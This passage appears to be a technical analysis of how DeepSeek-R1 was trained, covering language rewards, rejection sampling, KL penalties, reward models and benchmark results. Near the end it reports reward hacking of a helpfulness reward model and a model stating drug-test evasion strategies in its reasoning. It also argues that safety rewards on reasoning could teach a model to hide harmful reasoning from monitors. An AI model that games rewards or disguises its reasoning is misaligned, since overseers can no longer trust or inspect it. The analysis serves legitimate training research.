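Reinforcement learning restored most of the reasoning performance. The AIME score rose back to 74.0 and SimpleQA to 28.2, and the programming scores passed R1-Zero's. IF-Eval barely changed. Arena-Hard fell by 3.8 points and AlpacaEval rose by 5.7, and DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning has little effect on scores on user-preference benchmarks.

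The small changes deserve little weight. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model three times, changing only the random seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They trained small add-on adapters on a much smaller model, so the spread may differ for DeepSeek's. Still, DeepSeek reports a single model at each stage, so a drop of 3.8 points on Arena-Hard could be chance. The changes of 15 to 25 points are much less likely to be.

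Dev2 did not fully catch up with R1-Zero in mathematics. It closed about four-fifths of the gap on AIME but only about half of the gap on CNMO, a competition held after the base model's training data ended. The demand for readable traces may explain the shortfall, but so may differences in length limit and training time, and these effects cannot be separated. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, while Dev2 trained with a limit of 32,768. All of R1's training took about 80 hours, compared with 198 for R1-Zero on the same number of chips.

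### What happens without the language reward

DeepSeek tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason by SFT on DeepSeek's data. The reward kept language consistency stable throughout reinforcement learning, whereas it declined steadily without the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

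The decline occurred even though the model had started from data that DeepSeek had cleaned of mixed-language traces. SFT adjusts the model once, and the pass/fail reward that comes next ignores how closely a trace resembles the SFT examples. The examples therefore set where reinforcement learning starts but do not keep the model there. More data may not help much either. DeepSeek describes this model as using R1's cold-start data, but says elsewhere that its distilled models were trained on a later set of about 800,000 examples. If this model was also trained on the later set, its language consistency declined despite far more data than the cold-start set contained.

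A KL penalty towards the cold-started model might also have kept the language consistent, but it would have had to be much stronger than DeepSeek's. Suppose the starting model mixes languages in 5% of its correct traces, a mixed trace has a tenth of its words in the wrong language, and training raises the share of mixed traces to 40%. The average language reward then falls by 0.035. The KL divergence of the new mixture from the old is about 0.56 nats, so a coefficient of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.00056, roughly a sixtieth of the lost language reward. Matching that loss would take a fixed reference model and a coefficient of about 0.06, or somewhat less if the divergence builds up token by token. A penalty that strong would also have restrained changes to Dev1's reasoning, which DeepSeek wanted to improve. DeepSeek's ablation varied only the language reward, so it did not test this alternative.

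Later experiments show the same decline in more detail. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training small, already instruction-tuned models with GRPO on school mathematics translated into five languages, with a reward for correct answers only. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered Ukrainian questions in text that was 83% Ukrainian. After training, its answers were 0.3% Ukrainian and almost entirely English, and its accuracy had risen from 54% to 71%. The switch came between about steps 100 and 250, just as accuracy jumped. The model occasionally continued in English, those attempts succeeded more often, and GRPO reinforced them.

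When the same model was trained on Chinese questions, 94% of its words were still Chinese at the end. A Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems still wrote 94% Korean after 2,000 steps, but the share was 14.5% when the mixture included harder problems. These results suggest that a model drifts away from a language when it gets more answers right in another.

An accuracy gap would also explain a result that seems to contradict DeepSeek's. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used SFT to teach models from three developers to reason in Greek, then trained one of them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not language. Afterwards, 98.2% of its traces were still in Greek, about the same as before. In their separate controlled comparison, changing only the language of the trace shifted accuracy by 1.4 points, which was within noise. If reasoning in English produces no more correct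 answers than reasoning in Greek, a correctness reward does not favor switching to English.

Traits learned from supervised data can therefore survive reinforcement learning, but this seems to happen when the reward doesn't depend on them. The language of final answers can drift as well as that of reasoning. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes a model meant to reason in English and reply in the user's language. After SFT, it replied in the wrong language to 12.2% of Korean prompts, and early reinforcement learning runs pushed it further towards English. A penalty of 0.5 for replying in the wrong language reduced the drift. The same training also made the model worse at following requests for short replies, for which the team reports no comparable penalty.

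### The price of holding the language

DeepSeek's ablation showed only a slight drop in performance, on coding, in a model that worked mainly in Chinese and English. The drop can be much larger in languages that the model reasons in less well. *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on competition mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Its soft language reward adds 0.1 when the output is in the question's language. The figures below are averages over the five languages.

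| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: traces in the question's language | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: traces in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 0.0 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| SFT on traces in the question's language | 30.0 | 98.8 | 29.4 | 99.4 |
| Reward for correctness only | 48.1 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus soft language reward | 36.7 | 99.9 | 55.6 | 99.9 |
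| R3S | 47.4 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

Keeping the reasoning in the target language lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the larger model and 11.4 on the smaller, which ended up less accurate than before any training. SFT alone kept the language almost as consistent but lowered accuracy far more. The small bonus used as a soft reward can also fail. On a third model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, it produced essentially no correct answers with Korean reasoning, although it worked for the other four languages. One possible reason is that GRPO can only reward traces that the model samples, and before training this model almost never solved a problem in Korean.

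R3S, the method Liu and colleagues propose, closes nearly all of the gap with correctness-only training. It trains the model to translate problems as well as solve them. When every attempt in the target language fails, it also gives the model the opening of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint. The comparison somewhat favors R3S, because the correctness-only baseline had no translation training or hints and might have improved with them. Even so, much of the gap appears to come from the model's weakness in the target language, which further training can reduce.

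### What a word count cannot detect

The language reward is based on a share of words, so it measures which language a trace uses but no other aspect of readability. Random English words in response to an English question would receive the full reward, as would one English sentence repeated for ten pages. Liu and colleagues note that requiring a model to reason in a language it is weaker in typically causes such repetition, and they withhold the correctness reward from traces that repeat themselves. The language reward also doesn't penalize missing steps in an argument or ordinary words used in a private sense.

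The share also ignores where the foreign words fall. A thousand-word trace with a hundred Chinese words scores 0.9 whether those words form one quoted passage or interrupt every sentence. To find short stretches in another language, Kirouane and Petrocheilos labelled the language of each sentence in about 150 traces per condition. Their Qwen model switched 16.4 times per 100 sentences before SFT and not at all afterwards. The share can also penalize harmless mixing, since an established English technical term in a Chinese argument lowers the reward without making the trace harder to read. Counting words also requires rules for formulas, code and Chinese text, which has no spaces between words, but DeepSeek gives only the ratio.

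Other groups drew the line differently. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a reward of 0 if a language detector finds only the question's language in both the reasoning and the answer, and −1 otherwise. *FEVO* (2025), on a model for financial reasoning, uses a penalty of 0.5 when the Chinese and English shares both fall below a threshold. For a question in Chinese with a Chinese answer, and a threshold of 80% chosen for illustration, the three rules give these values:

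| Chain of thought | Share of words | All or nothing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% Chinese, 5% English | 0.95 | −1 if the detector reports both | 0 |
| Half Chinese, half English | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| All English | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The threshold tolerates technical terms but also accepts English reasoning on a Chinese question. The all-or-nothing rule rejects such reasoning but may treat one borrowed phrase like a complete change of language. DeepSeek's proportional reward avoids both extremes but, like the other two, doesn't measure whether a reader can follow the argument.

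### Whether reinforcement learning needs a cold start

R1-Zero showed that a strong base model can learn to reason without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, but weaker models often need it. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning straight from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B did significantly worse than SFT, so the team fine-tuned those two models before reinforcement learning, but not Qwen2.5-7B. In product recommendation, *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025) found that a model without prior SFT earned lower and more erratic rewards and never matched the model that had it.

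The need for a cold start also depends on how unusual the required behaviour is. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only after the model has produced it. If a pattern appears in one trace in 10,000, about one in 625 groups of 16 samples will contain it. If a cold start raises the rate to one trace in ten, about four groups in five will. In *InftyThink+* (2026), the model must reason within a prescribed structure, and training collapsed without a cold start but improved steadily with one.

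*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments with and without a cold start. The team skipped it in the main experiments because its Qwen models already followed instructions well and earlier work on a similar system had found only a marginal benefit. But the team also wanted a model that could abandon a confused line of reasoning and start again. The starting model rarely did this, so the team fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted a few misleading steps followed by a restart.

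Examples drawn from the model itself may not be enough for such cases. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), reinforcement learning alone improved on the base model but mostly produced reasoning without backtracking, and it fell short on Sudoku and logic-grid puzzles. A model given a short warm-up on its own samples also had trouble with Sudoku. DeepSeek's examples came from R1-Zero, which had already learned to stop and recheck, so they could teach the base model to do this, which it rarely did before. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) reports that a brief cold start gets a model to imitate several reasoning skills, but that it takes reinforcement learning to turn them into measurable gains, much as Dev2 improved on Dev1.

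All these comparisons concern accuracy and training stability, whereas DeepSeek introduced its cold start mainly to make traces pleasant to read. R1-Zero had neither a cold start nor a language reward, Dev2 had both, and the ablation removed only the language reward. DeepSeek reports no run that added the language reward to R1-Zero's recipe. Such a run might have produced traces in one language without any supervised data, but nothing in its reward would have encouraged the first-person style or the worked solution after the reasoning.

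## Rejection sampling and retraining from the base model

Dev2 had recovered most of R1-Zero's reasoning ability, but it followed instructions no better than the cold-start model. DeepSeek also describes its traces as sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", even though the model had been trained on tidied examples and then rewarded for staying in one language. In the third stage, DeepSeek used Dev2 to write a large set of solutions, discarded the unsuitable ones and added examples of general tasks. It then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this data instead of training Dev2 further. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the new model Dev3.

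### How DeepSeek built the dataset

DeepSeek used rejection sampling on a large set of reasoning problems, sampling several responses to each from Dev2 and keeping only the correct ones. The earlier reinforcement learning had used only problems with answers that a rule could check. DeepSeek now added problems that needed a judge, and for some of them DeepSeek-V3 compared Dev2's response with a reference answer. In the sample prompt for this task, DeepSeek instructs V3 to mark a response correct only if both its reasoning and its conclusion agree with the reference.

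DeepSeek also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The language reward had not covered paragraph length or layout. A coding trace that DeepSeek published from the dataset still contains lines of Python, but without code block markup, so the filter seems to have targeted formatting rather than code. DeepSeek doesn't say how long a paragraph could be, how it detected mixed languages or what share of the samples it discarded. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained.

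About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, along with software work such as program repair and web design. DeepSeek reused some of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, V3 also generated a chain of thought to precede the answer. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, no technical formatting, and an opening that works out what the user needs. People then checked the outputs for accuracy. In one example, the user wants a short poem with a prescribed ending, and the trace contains the choice of an underwater theme, a comparison of rhyme schemes and a plan for the stanzas. Greetings such as "hello" got no chain of thought. On general tasks, Dev3 therefore learned to reason readably from text that V3 wrote to these specifications, rather than from Dev2's filtered output.

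| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The general row falls short of 200,000 examples, probably because the code row includes some of the software work. General examples make up 22% of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens, because they are short. If training weights every token equally, mathematics and code account for more than nine-tenths of what the model learns to imitate. DeepSeek reports that creating its SFT datasets took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for training R1.

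### The acceptance rate as a KL divergence

For any one prompt, the filter's effect has an exact size in nats. Suppose Dev2 answers a question correctly 60% of the time and half of its correct traces are readable. The filter then accepts 30% of the samples. Each acceptable trace becomes 1/0.3, or 3.33, times as common among the kept samples as in Dev2's output, and every other trace disappears. The kept samples therefore follow the filtered model for this stricter check, with Dev2 as the reference, and their KL divergence from Dev2 is minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate:

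$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{kept}\,\|\,\text{Dev2})=-\log 0.3=1.20\ \text{nats}.$$

Checking correctness contributes $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51 nats, and checking readability contributes $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. The length of the traces does not affect the result.

A further round of reinforcement learning could instead reward only correct answers and apply a KL penalty towards Dev2. As the penalty coefficient shrinks, the optimum moves up to 0.51 nats from Dev2 and wrong answers vanish, but half of the remaining traces are still unreadable. The filter also removes this unreadable half, which moves the distribution 0.69 nats further from Dev2 than the penalised optimum.

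The readability test causes this difference, and DeepSeek could in principle have included it in the reward. If only traces that were both correct and readable earned a reward of 1, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would approach the same distribution as rejection sampling when the penalty coefficient shrank toward zero. By Dymetman's formula linking the coefficient to a target pass rate, a coefficient of 0.33 would make 90% of traces acceptable, at a divergence of 0.79 nats.

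Filtering is a more dependable way to reach that distribution, because discarding samples needs no optimisation. The remaining samples have the right proportions however hard the distribution is to learn. SFT can then train on them directly, for a reason that Dymetman sets out. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, including responses that fail the check, whereas the filtered model gives failures zero probability. The KL divergence of the language model from the filtered model is therefore infinite, so a reverse KL objective cannot use the filtered model as its target. SFT uses the divergence in the other direction, which is finite and can be reduced by training.

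A model trained by SFT on filtered samples can still produce outputs that fail the filter. In Dymetman's three-token example, a weak KL penalty had collapsed the small model's output almost entirely onto one passing sequence. The best fit in the forward direction stayed much closer to the full range of passing sequences. The divergence from the filtered model to the fitted one was about 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 under the weak penalty. However, only 39% of the fitted model's sequences passed, barely more than the 35% of the model it started from. A large language model should fit its examples far better, but not perfectly, so Dev3 could occasionally mix languages even after training on data with no mixing.

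### What the restart discards

DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the new dataset, with the same settings as for the cold start, rather than continuing from Dev2's weights. It gives no reason for this choice and reports no run of the alternative, but the two approaches have very different effects on behaviour missing from the data.

Fine-tuning Dev2 on its own accepted samples would have made acceptable traces more common but left much of the rest of the model unchanged, including its habits on kinds of prompts missing from the dataset. Retraining from the base model removes everything learned in the cold start and the first reinforcement learning stage, except what the examples teach again. Training on the 600,000 traces restores Dev2's methods of reasoning, but not its language mixing, because the filter removed mixed-language traces. It also doesn't restore skills that the prompts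 never required. A KL penalty has the opposite default, since the model keeps the reference model's behaviour until the reward for changing it outweighs the penalty.

Restarting from the base model also removes any drift from it that could have built up under a moving reference. But language mixing could reappear wherever the new examples do not suppress it. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero may have mixed Chinese and English because the base model's training text was mostly in those languages. Another drawback of restarting is that SFT tends to disturb existing skills more than reinforcement learning does for the same gain.

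The dataset's reasoning examples come from Dev2, and most of its examples of general skills come from DeepSeek-V3. A KL penalty towards a single reference model could not have combined the strengths of both. A penalty towards Dev2 would have preserved its faults along with its reasoning. If the reference had been V3, the penalty would have encouraged good general replies but discouraged long, self-checking traces, which V3 seldom wrote.

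In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on a smaller scale whether reasoning survives this kind of transfer. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, then sampled the trained model up to 128 times per problem and kept one correct solution for each problem it solved. Fine-tuning the original base model on these 14,512 solutions raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 51.3, compared with 50.9 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

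The retrained model scored lower than the reinforcement-learned model on general reasoning, averaged over twelve other tests. It scored 33.8 against 42.9 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and 19.4 against 45.7 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Answer format may explain part of the MMLU-Pro gap. A model fine-tuned on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 on that test, far worse than guessing on questions with up to ten options, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many of its answers.

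Hou and colleagues next trained the base model on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many per problem as reinforcement learning had produced, and its general reasoning came close to that of the reinforcement-learned model. Adding about 98,000 wrong solutions brought it level or slightly ahead. To find out why size mattered, they had another model label the method used in each solution, which gave 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other subjects. This suggests that training on enough varied samples per problem can transfer most of what reinforcement learning taught. DeepSeek's dataset was much larger, but DeepSeek does not say how many distinct problems it contained.

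### Dev2 and Dev3 compared

| Benchmark | Dev2 | Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 73.2 | 75.6 | 85.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 72.0 | 78.1 | 86.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 49.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 44.6 | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| AIME 2024 (American school mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
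| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school mathematics) | 73.9 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| C-SimpleQA (factual recall in Chinese) | 64.2 | 66.9 | 68.0 |

Retraining from the base model preserved reasoning performance. Dev3 scored slightly higher than Dev2 on both mathematics competitions, although its weights had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched R1-Zero on AIME.

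The largest gain was on Aider-Polyglot, followed by AlpacaEval and IF-Eval. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the general data and the software-engineering data for the improvements on AlpacaEval and Aider. This is plausible because Dev2 had been trained on little of either, but DeepSeek reports no run without those data. The gain on Aider may also come partly from learning its required edit format, since the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug repair in real projects, rose by only one point.

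Dev3's scores fell by 5.5 points on C-Eval and 3.3 on SimpleQA, to almost exactly V3's scores. Most of its other general scores also moved towards V3's. These results are consistent with Dev3 learning general tasks from V3's examples and picking up V3's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

Fine-tuning the base model may lower these two scores whatever examples are used, which would also explain the results. Dev1 had also scored below the base model on both tests, with 85.7 on C-Eval, and reinforcement learning then raised both scores. Dev3's factual recall in Chinese improved, so it did not forget facts of every kind. Two benchmarks are not enough to choose between the explanations.

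This stage depended on having another model that already followed instructions and conversed well. V3 supplied general examples, wrote chains of thought for some of them and judged some of the reasoning answers. A developer without such a model would need another source for all three. Most of the examples contain a single request and a single reply, which DeepSeek warns may limit the model in longer conversations.

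The benchmarks show that the filter and the restart did not damage reasoning, but DeepSeek gives no measure of readability for Dev2 or Dev3, so we can't tell how much more readable the traces became.

### Problems without a readable solution

Filtering can only choose among traces that Dev2 produces. Suppose Dev2 solves a hard problem 2% of the time and half of those solutions are readable. The filter then accepts 1% of samples, so 16 samples have about a 15% chance of including an acceptable one. For the earlier problem, with an acceptance rate of 30%, the chance is above 99%. If DeepSeek kept every acceptable trace, the easier problem would also contribute 30 times as many examples on average. More sampling would recover some hard problems, but DeepSeek says only that it took multiple samples, not how many.

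Rejection sampling depends heavily on the strength of the sampling model. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes a simple version in which the model attempts once each training problem in GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school-level word problems. Keeping only the correct attempts left 4,000 to 7,000 problems, depending on the model, so nearly half were lost at the low end.

A readability filter also tends to favour short traces. If a trace has a 5% chance of switching language in every thousand tokens, a 2,000-token trace stays in one language 90% of the time and a 20,000-token trace only 36% of the time. Hard problems usually need longer traces, so the filter removes a larger share of their correct solutions, and they have fewer to begin with.

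There is little sign that this hurt Dev3's accuracy. Dev3 scored 33.2% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, up from Dev2's 30.4%, and its score on the medium ones was almost unchanged. But Dev3 would have had the fewest readable examples to learn from on hard problems, and accuracy doesn't measure whether its traces on them stayed readable.

### Correct answers and sound reasoning

A correct answer can come from unsound reasoning. If a model truly solves a four-option question in 10% of attempts and guesses at random in the rest, about 32% of its attempts end in the right answer, and more than two-thirds of those are guesses. A filter that checks only the answer keeps all of these guesses, and rules about language, paragraphs and code blocks would not remove one that comes with a fluent, well-formatted argument.

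Some developers check the reasoning as well as the answer. *ReThinker* (2026) describes a filter for scientific reasoning that also removes traces whose reasoning contradicts the output. The filter would catch a trace that argues for one option and then picks another, but a consistent argument with a false step could still pass.

Rejection sampling can also err by discarding a trace that contains useful reasoning because it ends in a wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters often learned more from model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers than from correct traces written by people. It suggests that model-written traces are easier to learn because they are closer to what the student model would write itself, and that many wrong traces contain correct steps. It concludes that final-answer accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality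 of the reasoning.

Training on wrong traces can do harm, however. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 traces with wrong answers and found that an early error typically carried through to the end. Much of the text after such an error would teach a model to build on a false step. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) likewise found that some of a mathematics model's wrong attempts reflected persistent misconceptions, while others were more scattered failures.

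The value of a strict correctness filter may therefore depend on how difficult the problems are. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared training on correct traces alone with training on a mixture of correct and wrong ones, and found no statistically significant difference on balanced subsets of the data. For easy tasks, training on correct traces alone was 4.78% better on AIME 2024, while for hard tasks the mixture was 1.66% better. Both effects are small and the second could well be noise, but it is in the same direction as the benefit that Hou and colleagues found from adding wrong solutions.

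These comparisons changed the correctness test and measured accuracy, so they don't show what is lost by applying DeepSeek's readability rules. The rules discard traces that reached the right answer, and some of those may contain methods that appear nowhere else in the data. If unusual methods tend to appear in hard-to-read traces, the rules would remove some of the variety that helped Hou and colleagues' retrained models on other subjects.

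## The final reinforcement learning stage and the finished DeepSeek-R1

Dev3 reasoned about as well as R1-Zero, but it still trailed DeepSeek-V3 on open-ended requests and on following instructions. DeepSeek put it through a second round of reinforcement learning, in which part of the reward came from learned models of human preference, and released the result as DeepSeek-R1. This stage most resembles the RLHF of 2022, and the original reason for a KL penalty, over-optimisation of a learned reward, fully applies here.

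### How the stage ran

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, about a sixth of the length of R1-Zero's run. DeepSeek kept most settings from the first reinforcement learning stage but lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the second to about 4%. The training samples therefore contained fewer of the unlikely tokens that probably caused much of the incoherence. But reinforcement learning can only penalise what the model samples, so it may have left many of those faults in place. The faults would seldom appear in DeepSeek's benchmarks, which it ran at a temperature of 0.6.

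For the first 1,300 steps, the rewards came from the same kinds of rules as before, including the language reward. DeepSeek added general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. If each step still used 32 questions, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions in total. DeepSeek had about 80,000 reasoning questions, 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness. It doesn't report the actual mix, but sampling them in proportion would have given the model about 5,300 helpfulness questions and about 1,000 harmlessness questions.

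### The two reward models

DeepSeek used V3 to produce the preference data for the helpfulness reward model, whereas OpenAI had paid people to rank responses for InstructGPT. V3 compared each pair of responses to a non-reasoning question four times, in random order so that it would not systematically favour the first or second. DeepSeek prompted V3 to write its own answer first, then judge the two responses on helpfulness, relevance and concision, and choose one of five verdicts. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

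The reward model has R1's architecture plus an output layer that gives each response a single number. In the usual form of training on pairs, the probability that response A beats response B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so a score says nothing by itself about whether a response is good.

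For harmlessness, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines, and trained a second reward model to classify each response separately. Each general question belongs to either the helpfulness or the harmlessness set, and only the matching reward model scores the responses to it. If the safety model classifies a flat refusal as safe, its score does not favour a useful and safe answer over that refusal.

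### Why the preference rewards ran for only 400 steps

DeepSeek saw reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, so its scores reflected little of this decline. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this risk as the reason for keeping the preference phase short.

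GRPO can make the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, however small. A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, so GRPO keeps training on the remaining differences even when they are mostly reward model errors. If half the responses in a group score 3.00 and half score 3.02, the standard deviation is 0.01, and a KL coefficient of 0.001 acts like one of 0.00001 would without the division.

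Even without that effect, a coefficient of 0.001 is too small to prevent reward hacking. If the reward model overrates responses with some fault by 0.5 points, the odds of a response having that fault rise by a factor of $e^{500}$ at the optimum. With a coefficient of 0.5, the factor would be only 2.7, and a fault in 1% of Dev3's responses would rise to 2.7%. But that coefficient would also hold back real improvements. A better style of answer, also rated 0.5 points higher and already present in 30% of responses, would rise to only 54%.

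The reference model may also have changed during the preference phase. If DeepSeek kept the earlier schedule, it replaced the reference at step 1,600, after 300 steps of preference training. From then on, the penalty would not have counted any drift before that step.

The penalty was so weak that the main safeguard was to stop early. In an idealised case, stopping early and applying a KL penalty have the same effect. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response $y$ by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $r(y)$ is the reward, and then rescales. After $t$ steps the factor is $e^{t\eta r(y)}$, which gives the optimal distribution under a KL penalty with a coefficient of $1/(t\eta)$. Stopping at 400 steps instead of 800 is then equivalent to doubling the coefficient. GRPO's updates don't follow this rule exactly, so the equivalence is only a guide.

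A KL penalty towards a fixed reference gives training a point at which to settle, whereas early stopping requires developers to choose the right moment. To do so, they have to track something other than the reward, as DeepSeek did with Codeforces, and they would miss a decline in anything they didn't measure. DeepSeek published no measure of readability beyond language consistency. It also reported no run with a stronger KL penalty, which might have allowed longer preference training.

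### What each reward model reads

DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary, the part of the response meant for the user, to limit interference with the reasoning. GRPO still applies the score to every token, so it reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-rated summary. But messy reasoning gets the same helpfulness score as clear reasoning if both lead to the same summary. Apart from the language and format rewards, the last stage did little to favour readable reasoning.

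The harmlessness reward model scores the reasoning as well as the summary. One reason is that a model can answer a request in its reasoning and then refuse it. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, gives an example in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was asked how to get round a drug test, set out detailed strategies in its reasoning, and then refused. A check on the final answer alone would pass this response, although anyone who could see the reasoning would have the strategies.

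Rewarding the reasoning text could also teach a model to hide problems, because the reward model can only penalize the problems it detects. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to risky questions are safe, 38% are harmful with reasoning that makes this obvious, and 2% are harmful with innocent-looking reasoning, which the reward model misses. With a small KL coefficient, the optimum removes the obvious cases and scales up the rest, leaving 96.8% safe responses and 3.2% disguised harmful ones. The fall in harmful responses from 40% to about 3% is a large gain, but reading the reasoning would no longer expose any of them, whereas it would have exposed 95% before training.

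This is an inference from how the reward works, and DeepSeek didn't test it. But its safety results suggest that the reward left much unsafe reasoning visible. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 without any outside filter scored 58.0 for safety when the judge couldn't see the reasoning and 35.0 when it could.

### The finished model

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev3 | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
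| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| AIME 2024 (American school mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school mathematics) | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 43.2 |
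| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 92.8 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 86.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 24.9 |
| C-SimpleQA (factual recall in Chinese) | 66.4 | 66.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 |

The table compares successive checkpoints and is not an ablation. Training from Dev3 to R1 took 1,300 steps with rule-based rewards alone and then 400 with preference rewards added, so the scores don't show how much each phase contributed. None of the benchmarks measures readability.

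The two largest gains are on open-ended requests, which the preference rewards targeted. Part of the Arena-Hard gain may come from DeepSeek's reward model, which was built from comparisons that V3 made in Arena-Hard's judging format, so training rewarded much the same qualities as the test does. However, R1 also did well with human judges on Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between replies from two anonymous models. In January 2025, after an adjustment for style, it shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206. Dev3 has no such ranking, so this result supports the quality of R1's replies but doesn't show which stage produced it.

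Scores on C-Eval and SimpleQA also recovered, as they had in the first round of reinforcement learning. Both were low after each SFT stage, even though Dev1 had trained mainly on rewritten traces from R1-Zero. V3's general examples are therefore less likely to be the only cause of Dev3's low scores.

R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some benchmarks. It was 9.3 points behind on CNMO, and it scored 71.5 against 75.8 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, a difference that DeepSeek marks as statistically significant. The last stage raised R1's CNMO score by only 1.5 points. R1 did much better than R1-Zero on other benchmarks, with a Codeforces rating of 2,029 against 1,444 and a score of 84.0 against 68.9 on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. If readable traces did limit R1's reasoning, they did so in only some subjects, and R1-Zero's longer training and higher length limit could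 also explain R1's lower scores there.

R1 still falls short of V3 on Chinese factual recall. In its first preprint, DeepSeek blamed this mainly on refusals after safety training and claimed that R1 could score above 70% without that training. Dev3, which had not yet undergone safety training, scored 66.9%. The claim therefore holds only if reinforcement learning without the safety reward would have raised the score further, as reinforcement learning did on SimpleQA. This is plausible, but DeepSeek published no run that tests it.

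R1 still mixes languages when the user writes in a language other than Chinese or English. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used only Chinese and English questions, so the language reward never applied to questions in any other language. The amount of reasoning also varies with language. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that, on questions about cultural values, R1 typically wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning in English but often wrote none in Chinese.

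### Following instructions

R1 scores 36.7 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval but 2.8 points lower than V3. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also found that R1 followed instructions less well than V3, though it noted that the two models differ in other ways besides reasoning. It also tested 14 models with and without a prompt to reason first. Reasoning lowered IF-Eval scores for 13 of them and scores on a second benchmark for all 14. R1 may therefore score slightly below V3 partly because it reasons before answering, and more instruction data might not close that gap.

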